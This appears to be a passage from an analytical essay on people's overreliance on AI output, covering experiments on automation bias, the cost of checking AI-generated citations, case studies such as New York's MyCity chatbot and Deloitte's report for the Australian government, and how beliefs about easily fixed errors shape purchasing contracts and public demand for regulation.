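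People also struggle to stay alert for rare errors. If a chatbot invents 1% of its citations, a lawyer who checks all 40 citations in each brief will find nothing wrong in about two briefs out of three, and her experience will suggest that checking is a waste of time.

An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* shows that people can miss errors in AI suggestions after a good early record. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures are not estimates for everyday practice, because the researchers had made up the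 suggestions and no hospital would knowingly buy a product that was wrong that often.

Checking also takes time, sometimes more than the AI saved. Suppose a chatbot saves a lawyer an hour of drafting and gives her a brief with 40 citations. Opening each case and reading the relevant passage takes four minutes, or 160 minutes in all. She spends 100 minutes more than she would have without the chatbot.

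| Check | Time for 40 citations | Effect on her day |
|---|---|---|
| Software looks up whether each case exists | Under a minute | Saves about an hour |
| She looks up each case herself, at one minute each | 40 minutes | Saves 20 minutes |
| She reads each cited passage, at four minutes each | 160 minutes | Loses 100 minutes |

When a lawyer saves an hour by using AI to write a document with 40 citations, part of that hour was probably reading that she would normally do before citing a case, and she now has to do it afterwards. If she checks only ten of the citations to keep the time saving, and one of the 40 is invented, she has a one in four chance of finding it.

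Better models make this problem worse in one respect. When a quarter of citations were invented, as with GPT-3.5, a lawyer found an invented citation for every 16 minutes of checking. At 1%, she finds one for every 400 minutes. Nearly seven hours may still be worth spending to avoid a court sanction, but few people will keep checking when they find nothing week after week.

Some people can't afford the tools they need to check an AI's output. One lawyer interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* took public defence cases without a Westlaw subscription and had only the free database that came with state bar membership. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that automation bias increases as outputs become harder to confirm independently. This is a problem because the outputs that are hardest to confirm are often the ones that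 most need checking.

### Experiments with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

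The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases where the researchers planted them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but overreliance was still substantial after 20 hours of training.

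Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a much simpler task, solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone can check an answer to one of these puzzles in seconds.

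In one experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles, and two thirds of the participants could ask an AI assistant for help. The researchers had set the assistant to give the tempting wrong answer on a random selection of about half the puzzles. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| Situation | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant available | 45.8% |
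| Assistant available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

These results partly support using the assistant. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, so an assistant that was wrong half the time still raised the overall score by five points. Participants were wrong to accept answers they could easily have tested, but they were not wrong to consult the assistant. Using it also raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%.

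AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and had an average confidence of 29.6, while those who could use it answered 10% correctly and had an average confidence of 75.9. People also stopped declining when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without their asking for it, as it does in many search engines.

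Checking an AI's sources gives only partial protection. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The doctors had to rate whether each source supported the answer, so they could not skip the check. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

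In cases where the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought no source supported the AI's answer kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. Doctors who thought at least one source supported it kept their own only 8 times out of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder.

On average, the doctors were right to give weight to sources. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought a source supported the AI's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But this habit fails when a source appears to support a wrong answer.

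Doctors don't always follow faulty advice this readily. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists harmfully adopted its wrong answer in 12 of those, or about one in 440 observations overall. They may have made their own mistakes in some of the other 108, but if they had followed wrong answers as often as the puzzle-solvers did, they would have adopted closer to 96.

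Two differences probably explain much of this. The pathologists were doing their usual work, with the evidence in front of them. Their AI was also wrong only 2.3% of the time, while half of the cases in the Pakistan trial contained planted errors. A checker who misses most errors still lets few through if the system seldom makes any.

Some evidence from everyday practice is reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the clinical notes of doctors whose consultations involved a chatbot from those of doctors whose consultations did not, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. But doctors who write their own notes may still miss an error.

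### How many people skip the check at work

Surveys are a weak guide to how many workers use AI output unchecked, because people can mean very different things by checking. The knowledge workers in the 2025 survey described earlier said they checked it, but someone who rereads an answer, finds it plausible and moves on may honestly report having checked it.

Practitioners' support for human checking doesn't show that it works. The 17 public defence staff interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* wanted mandatory human verification, but 59% of them had never used AI professionally, so most had not had to check its output at work.

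Records of behaviour would better show how often people check AI answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured checking by counting how often people clicked on links or searched the web before giving a final answer. An employer could do the same with a company chatbot. If staff used 1,000 answers that cited sources and opened a source for 60 of them, at least 940 went without that check. Some of those would be harmless, such as a suggested subject line for an email, so the employer would also need to know what people used the answers for.

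### Whether correcting beliefs reduces overreliance

If people rely too much on AI because they have mistaken beliefs about it, teaching them how it works should help. Some evidence supports this. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more also consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments. Those not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those extremely familiar with it. But people who trust AI or know little about it may differ in other ways, so researchers have to change people's beliefs and see whether their behaviour changes too.

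Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles along with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students read a text explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next token, what its limits are and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
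|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |

On average, students who read the text accepted bad advice from ChatGPT about 0.3 fewer times and rejected good advice about 0.7 more times. The first difference could easily be due to chance, while the second was statistically significant. The students who read the text became more suspicious of ChatGPT without becoming better at telling when it was wrong.

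With only 36 students, the experiment could have missed a useful reduction in overreliance. The text may also not have corrected the belief that mattered most. Students who read it said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance, including a five-minute one by Morrill and Noetel that also made people reject good advice less often. Those experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust ChatGPT differently.

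A general instruction to be sceptical of AI advice can do harm. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments in which 131 participants classified geometric shapes or decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Those told to remain sceptical and review each piece of AI advice critically performed worse than those given neutral instructions. The researchers made the advice much less accurate partway through, but afterwards both groups reported more trust in it and less distrust.

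Warnings worked better in the three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. People told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its mistakes than people told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and biases also helped. But in the third experiment, people who received the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

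These results may differ because the tasks differed in difficulty. Almost anyone can see whether a sample has more dark cells than light ones, so a warned participant who looked again would usually get the right answer. The students in Estonia faced harder puzzles, and doubting ChatGPT did not help them solve the puzzles. A warning makes people rely on their own judgement, which helps only if their judgement is good.

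Warnings about an AI system should be more useful when they identify where it goes wrong. "This tool often misses exceptions in state law" is more useful to a lawyer than "AI can make mistakes" because it identifies what to look up. Earlier attempts to teach people a model's failure patterns brought no benefit. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examined why. The models did have patterns that people could have learned, so the problem was probably the method for finding them. A user study that measured success differently did show a benefit from teaching.

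Training can also improve only part of the work. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and how to write prompts. The AI then copied users' mistaken rankings into its advice less often, but users' errors still spread into its answers and made the users' results worse. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* found that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with it by more than novices did.

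Developers could instead have the product show how uncertain each answer is. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more but no better at spotting its errors. Marking it on the relations between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they used the marks as a substitute for checking. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that explanations tend to make people accept right and wrong answers alike, while sources that people can verify reduce overreliance when the AI is wrong.

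### Where checking works

Human checking works well when errors are easy to detect. A programmer who asks an AI for code that sorts invoices by date can run it on ten invoices and see at once whether the order is right. She may still miss a fault that appears only with invoices from a leap year, but she can find the obvious errors with almost no effort. Checking whether a court case exists is also easy, especially if software does it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, in which people overrelied less when the AI's explanation was easy to digest.

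The bat-and-ball puzzles show that people don't always think to do a check, even when it is easy. An employer can help by making the check a separate task with its own time and a named person responsible for it. With the 40 citations, software could confirm that every case exists, and a second lawyer could spend an hour reading the 15 passages most important to the argument. That leaves 25 citations unread, but the office knows which ones they are. The hour of checking also cancels the hour saved on drafting, so the office should count it before deciding whether to buy the tool.

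Work done without AI contains errors too. The dermatology doctors were wrong on nearly 30% of questions when they worked alone. In the Vals AI comparison of legal research, lawyers without AI scored below all four products. It is more useful for a manager to compare an AI-assisted report with what her staff would have written in the same time than with a perfect report.

A human checker can make the results worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One reason is that people, especially highly trained experts, often override advice they have learned is more accurate than their own judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which doctors using an AI model did not reliably outperform the model alone.

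*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, found that 46 of about 315 attempts failed because the student ignored a correct suggestion, and 13 because the student followed a wrong one. Telling those students to be more sceptical would probably have lowered their marks.

### Mistaken beliefs, time pressure and incentives

Shaw and Nave's other two experiments tested whether time and money change how people treat wrong advice. In the second, 485 people solved puzzles with either a 30-second limit or no limit. The limit made them less accurate overall but had little effect on whether they accepted wrong advice. People who consulted the assistant followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without. Extra time alone did not make them check. We can infer little from this about the lawyer with 160 minutes of reading and a filing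 due tomorrow, because the puzzles took seconds to check and she doesn't have enough time to do her checking.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the others. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Payment and feedback together helped people tell good advice from bad, whereas the Estonian text had made students reject both.

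Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, and told them when they were wrong. Among people who could consult the AI, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 33% that people without AI achieved for the same stakes. The improvement could have come from better incentives, more accurate beliefs about the AI, or both, because participants who were told they were wrong after following the assistant also learned that it made mistakes.

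Much of the overreliance remained despite each of these measures. Even with money and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants accepted nearly 58% of the assistant's wrong answers. People under the same conditions but without an assistant solved 64.2% of the puzzles, so many of the participants who had one could probably have noticed the errors. Some people seem to stop thinking once they have an answer, regardless of what they believe about AI or how much they stand to gain.

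Mistaken beliefs about AI probably account for the smaller share of overreliance among professionals, though the evidence doesn't allow an exact division between causes. Doctors with 20 hours of training still followed planted errors, and some lawyers who knew that chatbots invent cases still filed invented ones. Where checking takes hours, the time required is probably the main cause. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students' knowledge of AI predicted how they relied on it, while motivation mostly determined how much. Beliefs probably matter more for people who have never heard that a chatbot can invent a source, such as some self-represented litigants, because they have no reason to start checking.

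A workplace experiment could separate these causes better than puzzles can. A large law firm could randomly give some of its paralegals a lesson on how chatbots invent and misdescribe cases, give others two extra paid hours per brief for checking, give a third group both, and give a fourth neither. It could then plant a few wrong citations in practice briefs and count how many each group caught and how many correct citations each group rejected.

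## How beliefs about easy fixes affect the buying of AI systems

A manager who buys an AI system has to judge its errors before her staff have worked with it. She usually signs a contract after seeing a demonstration and hearing an accuracy figure, and she expects the supplier to fix the remaining errors after delivery. Suppose a city office wants a chatbot to answer business owners' questions. The demonstration goes well, and the supplier quotes 92% accuracy and says the figure will improve with use.

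| Step | Belief that can mislead the buyer | What she could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | What works in the meeting will work for every caller | A trial on questions that callers have really asked |
| Accuracy figure | The other 8% are faults that engineers will remove | The test questions and a list of the wrong answers |
| Contract | A general promise of quality covers AI errors | A maximum error rate and a way to measure it |
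| After delivery | The product learns from users' corrections | New tests after every change, and a date for deciding whether to stop |

A buyer risks paying now for accuracy she expects later, though the supplier may be right that accuracy will improve. She usually knows less than the supplier, whose marketing may promise too much, as the "hallucination-free" claims for legal tools did. Even LinkedIn's engineers, who were building their own product, found that the last errors took far longer to fix than the first month's progress suggested.

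Buyers seldom record what they expect to happen to an AI system's errors, so the public cases mostly show what officials and managers said after something went wrong, when they had a decision to defend.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city promoted it as a source of "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). In March 2024 journalists found that the chatbot was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops that they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It was also telling landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, which is illegal in all but rare cases.

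Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, expressed confidence in the chatbot at a panel recorded that month. He said that it had "garnered trust". He also mentioned the Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a passenger and said, "That can't happen to government."

On 2 April, Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot at a press conference (NYC Mayor's Office, 2024). He said that technology had to go into the real world "to iron out the kinks", and promised, "We're going to fix them". His chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that at first sent drivers the wrong way but was now "almost perfected". Adams also said that such a product is never perfect, and that real use might teach a city to take it down. A deputy mayor promised only that updates would reduce wrong answers "as much as possible".

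The MapQuest comparison is misleading because the chatbot is not a database, and the city had no single record it could correct to fix the false statement about tips. The deputy mayor also asked users for feedback so that the tool "can learn and we can learn". Staff can learn from complaints, but a shop owner who asks whether she may refuse cash and is wrongly told yes has no reason to complain, because she doesn't know the rule.

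*New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024) reports that the city's technology office expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week. Two days after the city's press conference, the chatbot was still giving the minimum wage as $15 an hour, though it had risen to $16. The city added a notice telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. A representative of the city's restaurants told Allen that a tool whose answers he had to check with lawyers "defeats the purpose".

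The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and apparently limited the questions it would take, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes. The city also expanded the chatbot in March 2025 to cover general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives the best account of the results.

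The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was over 95% accurate every week and had nearly zero hallucinations. The auditors objected that the office had divided by prompts recorded instead of questions asked. Dividing by questions asked gave an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025. A buyer told "84.8%" would expect about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 5 for a buyer told "95%".

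The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the office reported that about 2.25% of all responses received negative feedback. Neither figure measures the error rate, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating and many of those who left none may have believed a wrong answer. To measure it, someone who knows the city's rules would have to grade a random sample of answers.

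Most of the failures the auditors describe are refusals and inconsistencies, not illegal advice. Asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. It could not help with a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but could when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". A refusal is better for a business owner than advice to break the law, so the city's changes may have helped, though they may also have left more questions unanswered, as instructions to abstain often do. The audit doesn't report how often the chatbot still gave illegal advice.

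In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. He was explaining a budget gap, which gave him a reason to be harsh. The city had taken it down by 4 February. At its summer 2025 rate of about 1,100 questions a month, the chatbot would have answered roughly 31,000 questions over 28 months, at a cost of about $16 each. It may therefore have been a poor purchase even with better answers.

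Officials said they expected to fix the errors, but that doesn't show why the city launched the chatbot. It may have wanted to be first, or to save staff time. The evidence about why the city kept the chatbot is stronger. When Adams was asked why it was still online, he answered that the city would fix it, and it stayed up for another 22 months.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

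A buyer can also receive AI errors without buying an AI system. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review whether the computer system behind a welfare compliance scheme worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and in August a journalist told the department that several of the report's sources did not exist.

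According to emails and letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written, one of them on five pages. It also cited an article that apparently did not exist and gave a real article the wrong title. According to Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, had spotted the errors, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

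Deloitte told the finance department in a letter that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case. It said the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. The department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

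These documents don't show what Deloitte's staff believed about the tools. A language model that doesn't look up sources can invent a missing page number as easily as a court case. Staff may have missed this risk because they thought formatting citations was clerical work, too simple to go wrong. They could equally have known about it and skipped the check because they were busy.

The department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance", and the contract made the last payment depend on a report that met professional standards. That clause allowed the department to demand the final A$97,587.11 back, about 22% of the contract's value, without having to prove anything about AI. Deloitte repaid the money, as the department confirmed to CFO Dive. The clause limited the department's financial loss, but it did not prevent the errors from being published, and an outside reader found them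 afterwards.

In September Deloitte corrected the report's references and its summary of the court case, and said its findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true if the findings rested on its analysis of the computer system. But preventing similar errors in the next report depends on whether the firm's staff check their citations.

### Changes of mind at Ford and Salesforce

Managers seldom admit that they expected too much of AI, but one at Ford did in June 2026. Charles Poon, the carmaker's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" believed that adding AI and feeding it Ford's design requirements would produce a high-quality product (quoted in Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*). Ford had added 350 experienced engineers, partly to train younger colleagues and reprogram AI tools that worked badly.

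Ford added the engineers over three years, some by internal promotion, and it kept the AI. This record supports a milder conclusion than the many headlines that presented Ford as bringing people back after AI failed. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that the company's camera system checks parts in 33 plants and alerts an operator when it finds a fault. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, found no indication in one of the news reports that the AI had malfunctioned or caused harm. Ford also rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, though nobody can separate the engineers' contribution from the cameras'.

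These systems are not language models, and Poon was wrong about how much experience AI could replace, not about how easily someone could correct its errors. His belief can distort a purchase much as a belief in easy fixes can, because a buyer who holds it does not budget for the experts who make the tool work.

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a product for building AI agents that handle customer service and other business tasks. In late 2025, Sanjna Parulekar, a Salesforce marketing executive, said the company had been more confident in language models a year earlier. She blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Salesforce was moving parts of Agentforce from language models to fixed rules.

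Salesforce disputes that it lost trust in language models. Madhav Thattai, an executive in its AI business, said in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company had always believed a language model was not enough on its own. He added that 90% consistency "is not okay" in finance or health care. Salesforce's chief executive had earlier put its agents' accuracy at about 93%. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) explains that language models produce likely outcomes, "not guaranteed ones", and that most AI systems fail between an impressive demonstration and large-scale use.

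Salesforce also sells the rule-based software, so it profits from this argument. But whatever its executives believed, it is sensible to use ordinary code for refunds, just as it is to use a calculator for sums.

### Accuracy in contracts and purchasing rules

A supplier has good reasons not to guarantee an error rate, because it can't control what people will ask or which documents the buyer will connect to the product. A disclaimer is easier to write than a guarantee. New York's disclaimer made business owners responsible for double-checking the answers, though they were the people least able to catch the errors.

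US federal purchasing rules give the buyer more of the work of checking AI systems. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. Under the memo, agencies should, where practicable, seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to those of actual use. The memo also strongly encourages requirements based on measured performance, so that agencies can assess a vendor's claims before awarding a contract and monitor the system afterwards.

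Contracts must let agencies evaluate the system regularly, and the memo encourages agencies to require vendors to correct changes in a model's performance, according to the National Law Review. A companion memo sets stricter rules for AI that largely determines decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. For these uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, monitor it continuously and offer timely human review, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

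These rules assume that accuracy can change after delivery, which is right for a product whose model the vendor may replace. Their weakness is that phrases such as "where practicable" leave much to the agency. They also would not have covered a case like Deloitte's, because the memo excludes AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, though it does ask agencies to consider requiring vendors to disclose such use.

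In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, formally proposed a contract clause on language models, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that contractors would have to ensure that models are "truthful" and "acknowledge uncertainty" where necessary. No current model would meet a strict reading of "truthful", and a loose reading sets no limit. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is easier to test, because a buyer can ask questions that have no answer and count how often the model invents one.

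Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to state each system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. That figure doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on the buyer's own questions.

A buyer who wants a guaranteed accuracy rate needs a large enough test. Suppose the contract promises 95% accuracy, and the buyer will accept the system if it gets no more than 5 of 100 questions wrong. A system that is exactly 95% accurate fails this test by chance nearly four times in ten, so a sensible supplier would refuse the terms. Allowing 8 errors makes such failures much rarer, but a system that is only 90% accurate then passes about one time in three. With 400 questions and a limit of 28 errors, a 95% accurate system fails only about 3% of the time, and a 90% accurate system passes about 3% of the time.

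The contract also has to settle who writes the questions, who grades the answers and whether "I don't know" counts as an error. Otherwise, the two sides can arrive at accuracy figures of 95% and 84.8% for the same chatbot. The contract should require a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Rejecting a useful system

A buyer who has learned to distrust accuracy claims can turn down a tool whose errors she could tolerate. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 people, described by Gibson (2026) in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A customer who can phone instead loses little by giving up on the chatbot, but a company that rejected a product in 2024 and never tested it again may be paying for work that a newer version does well.

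In *Building AI products*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that a tool can be useful even when it gives wrong answers. He reports that ChatGPT got most points about applying for an Indian visa partly or completely wrong, but says the same output could be good or bad depending on why someone wanted it. He suggests designing products on the assumption that the model will make mistakes, for example by limiting a product to a narrow task and showing users what they can ask.

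To decide whether errors are tolerable, a buyer can compare their cost with the cost of errors in current practice. For each kind of question,

cost = number of questions × (cost of answering + error rate × cost of an error).

A hypothetical office gets 1,000 questions a month from business owners. Of these, 900 are routine, such as where to find a form, and a wrong answer wastes $20 of someone's time. The other 100 are about legal duties, and a wrong answer costs the business an average of $2,000 in fines and back pay. Each answer costs $6 from staff, who get 3% wrong, and 50 cents from a chatbot, which gets 8% wrong.

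| Who answers | Answering | Routine errors | Legal errors | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff answer everything | $6,000 | $540 | $6,000 | $12,540 |
| Chatbot answers everything | $500 | $1,440 | $16,000 | $17,940 |
| Chatbot answers routine questions, staff answer legal ones | $1,050 | $1,440 | $6,000 | $8,490 |

The office gives up a saving of about $4,000 a month if it rejects the chatbot for making more mistakes than staff, and it causes about $5,400 a month of extra harm if it lets the chatbot answer everything. Sending legal questions to staff and the rest to the chatbot saves money even if the sorting is imperfect, since about 43 of the 100 legal questions would have to reach the chatbot by mistake before the saving disappeared.

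A belief in easy fixes can reverse the office's decision. If the office expects the supplier to halve the error rate to 4%, letting the chatbot answer everything appears to cost $9,220, well below the cost of staff. But an office that buys on that expectation loses money every month until the error rate falls below the break-even point of about 5.5%, which may never happen. The contract could instead keep legal questions with staff until a test shows that the chatbot has reached an agreed error rate.

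An office can also make a bad purchase without any mistaken belief. In this example, most of the cost of errors falls on business owners, not the office. The chatbot costs the office $500 a month and the staff cost it $6,000, so a manager who knows exactly how often the chatbot is wrong may still choose it for everything.

The example leaves out the cost of setting up and monitoring the chatbot, which at 1,000 questions a month could exceed the saving. It also treats errors as separate events, although a chatbot may give the same wrong answer about tips to every restaurant that asks. Few offices know how often their own staff are wrong. To find out, the manager could put several hundred past questions to both the staff and the chatbot, including extra legal questions because errors on those cost the most. A lawyer could then grade the answers without knowing which ones came from the chatbot.

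## How beliefs about easy fixes affect demands for regulation

People harmed by an AI error, like the business owners whom New York's chatbot misinformed, often had no say in buying or building the system. Governments can protect them with rules. Whether people ask for rules, and which ones, may depend on how easily they think companies could remove the errors.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a local electrician has a criminal record, and three of his neighbours hear about it. Anna assumes the company will correct the mistake in its next update, so she sees no need for a law. Ben thinks the company could correct it today but can't be bothered, so he wants a law that requires companies to correct such mistakes and fines those that refuse. Carla thinks nobody can reliably correct it, so she wants a law that stops chatbots from answering questions about private people.

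Anna and Ben both believe that the error is easy to fix, but they want opposite things. The usual worry about treating AI errors as software bugs is that it leads people to reason like Anna. New York's mayor did so when he defended keeping the city's chatbot online on the grounds that the city would fix it.

### What the polls show

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a survey of 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*.

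Even if many Americans share Anna's view, at least half still support regulation. But people may want rules for reasons unrelated to errors. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of people with jobs worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Someone can expect chatbots to become perfectly accurate and still want a law about those losses.

The Annenberg survey weakly suggests that optimism reduces demand for regulation. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Only about 90 people were in the second group, so the 43% could easily be off by ten points. These optimists may also have been thinking about medical research or the economy rather than whether companies will fix AI errors.

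The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports on another survey, by the Pew Research Center, in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop it responsibly. Ben would be in the second group, but so would people who distrust companies because of how they handle personal data.

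Many people want AI checked before its release. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68% of respondents to a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 90% thought it important to verify that AI products for children are "safe" before use.

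People who answer that question may be picturing the tests that toys go through. A toy whose paint contains no lead when an inspector tests it will contain none next year. A chatbot can give safe replies in 3,000 test conversations and still, under the 3/n rule, give a dangerous reply in up to one in a thousand conversations. Such a test is still worth doing because it catches common failures, but "verified as safe" implies more than the test can show.

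None of these polls asked whether people thought companies could remove the errors, and the link between that belief and views on regulation appears to be untested. A Rutgers University survey came closest by measuring both knowledge of AI and views on policy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 adults wanted strict regulation, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. Participants also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about the same as guessing. Rutgers does not report whether people who scored higher wanted different rules.

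Even a survey that asked about fixes could miss the effect. Suppose 30% of people who think like Anna want more rules, compared with 90% of people who think like Ben. If the two groups are the same size, 60% of all people who believe in easy fixes want more rules. If 60% of people who think errors are hard to fix also want more rules, the survey will show no difference between the two beliefs. It will miss the 60-point difference that beliefs about companies made among people who believe in easy fixes. To detect it, the survey would have to ask both whether companies could fix the errors and whether they would do so without a law.

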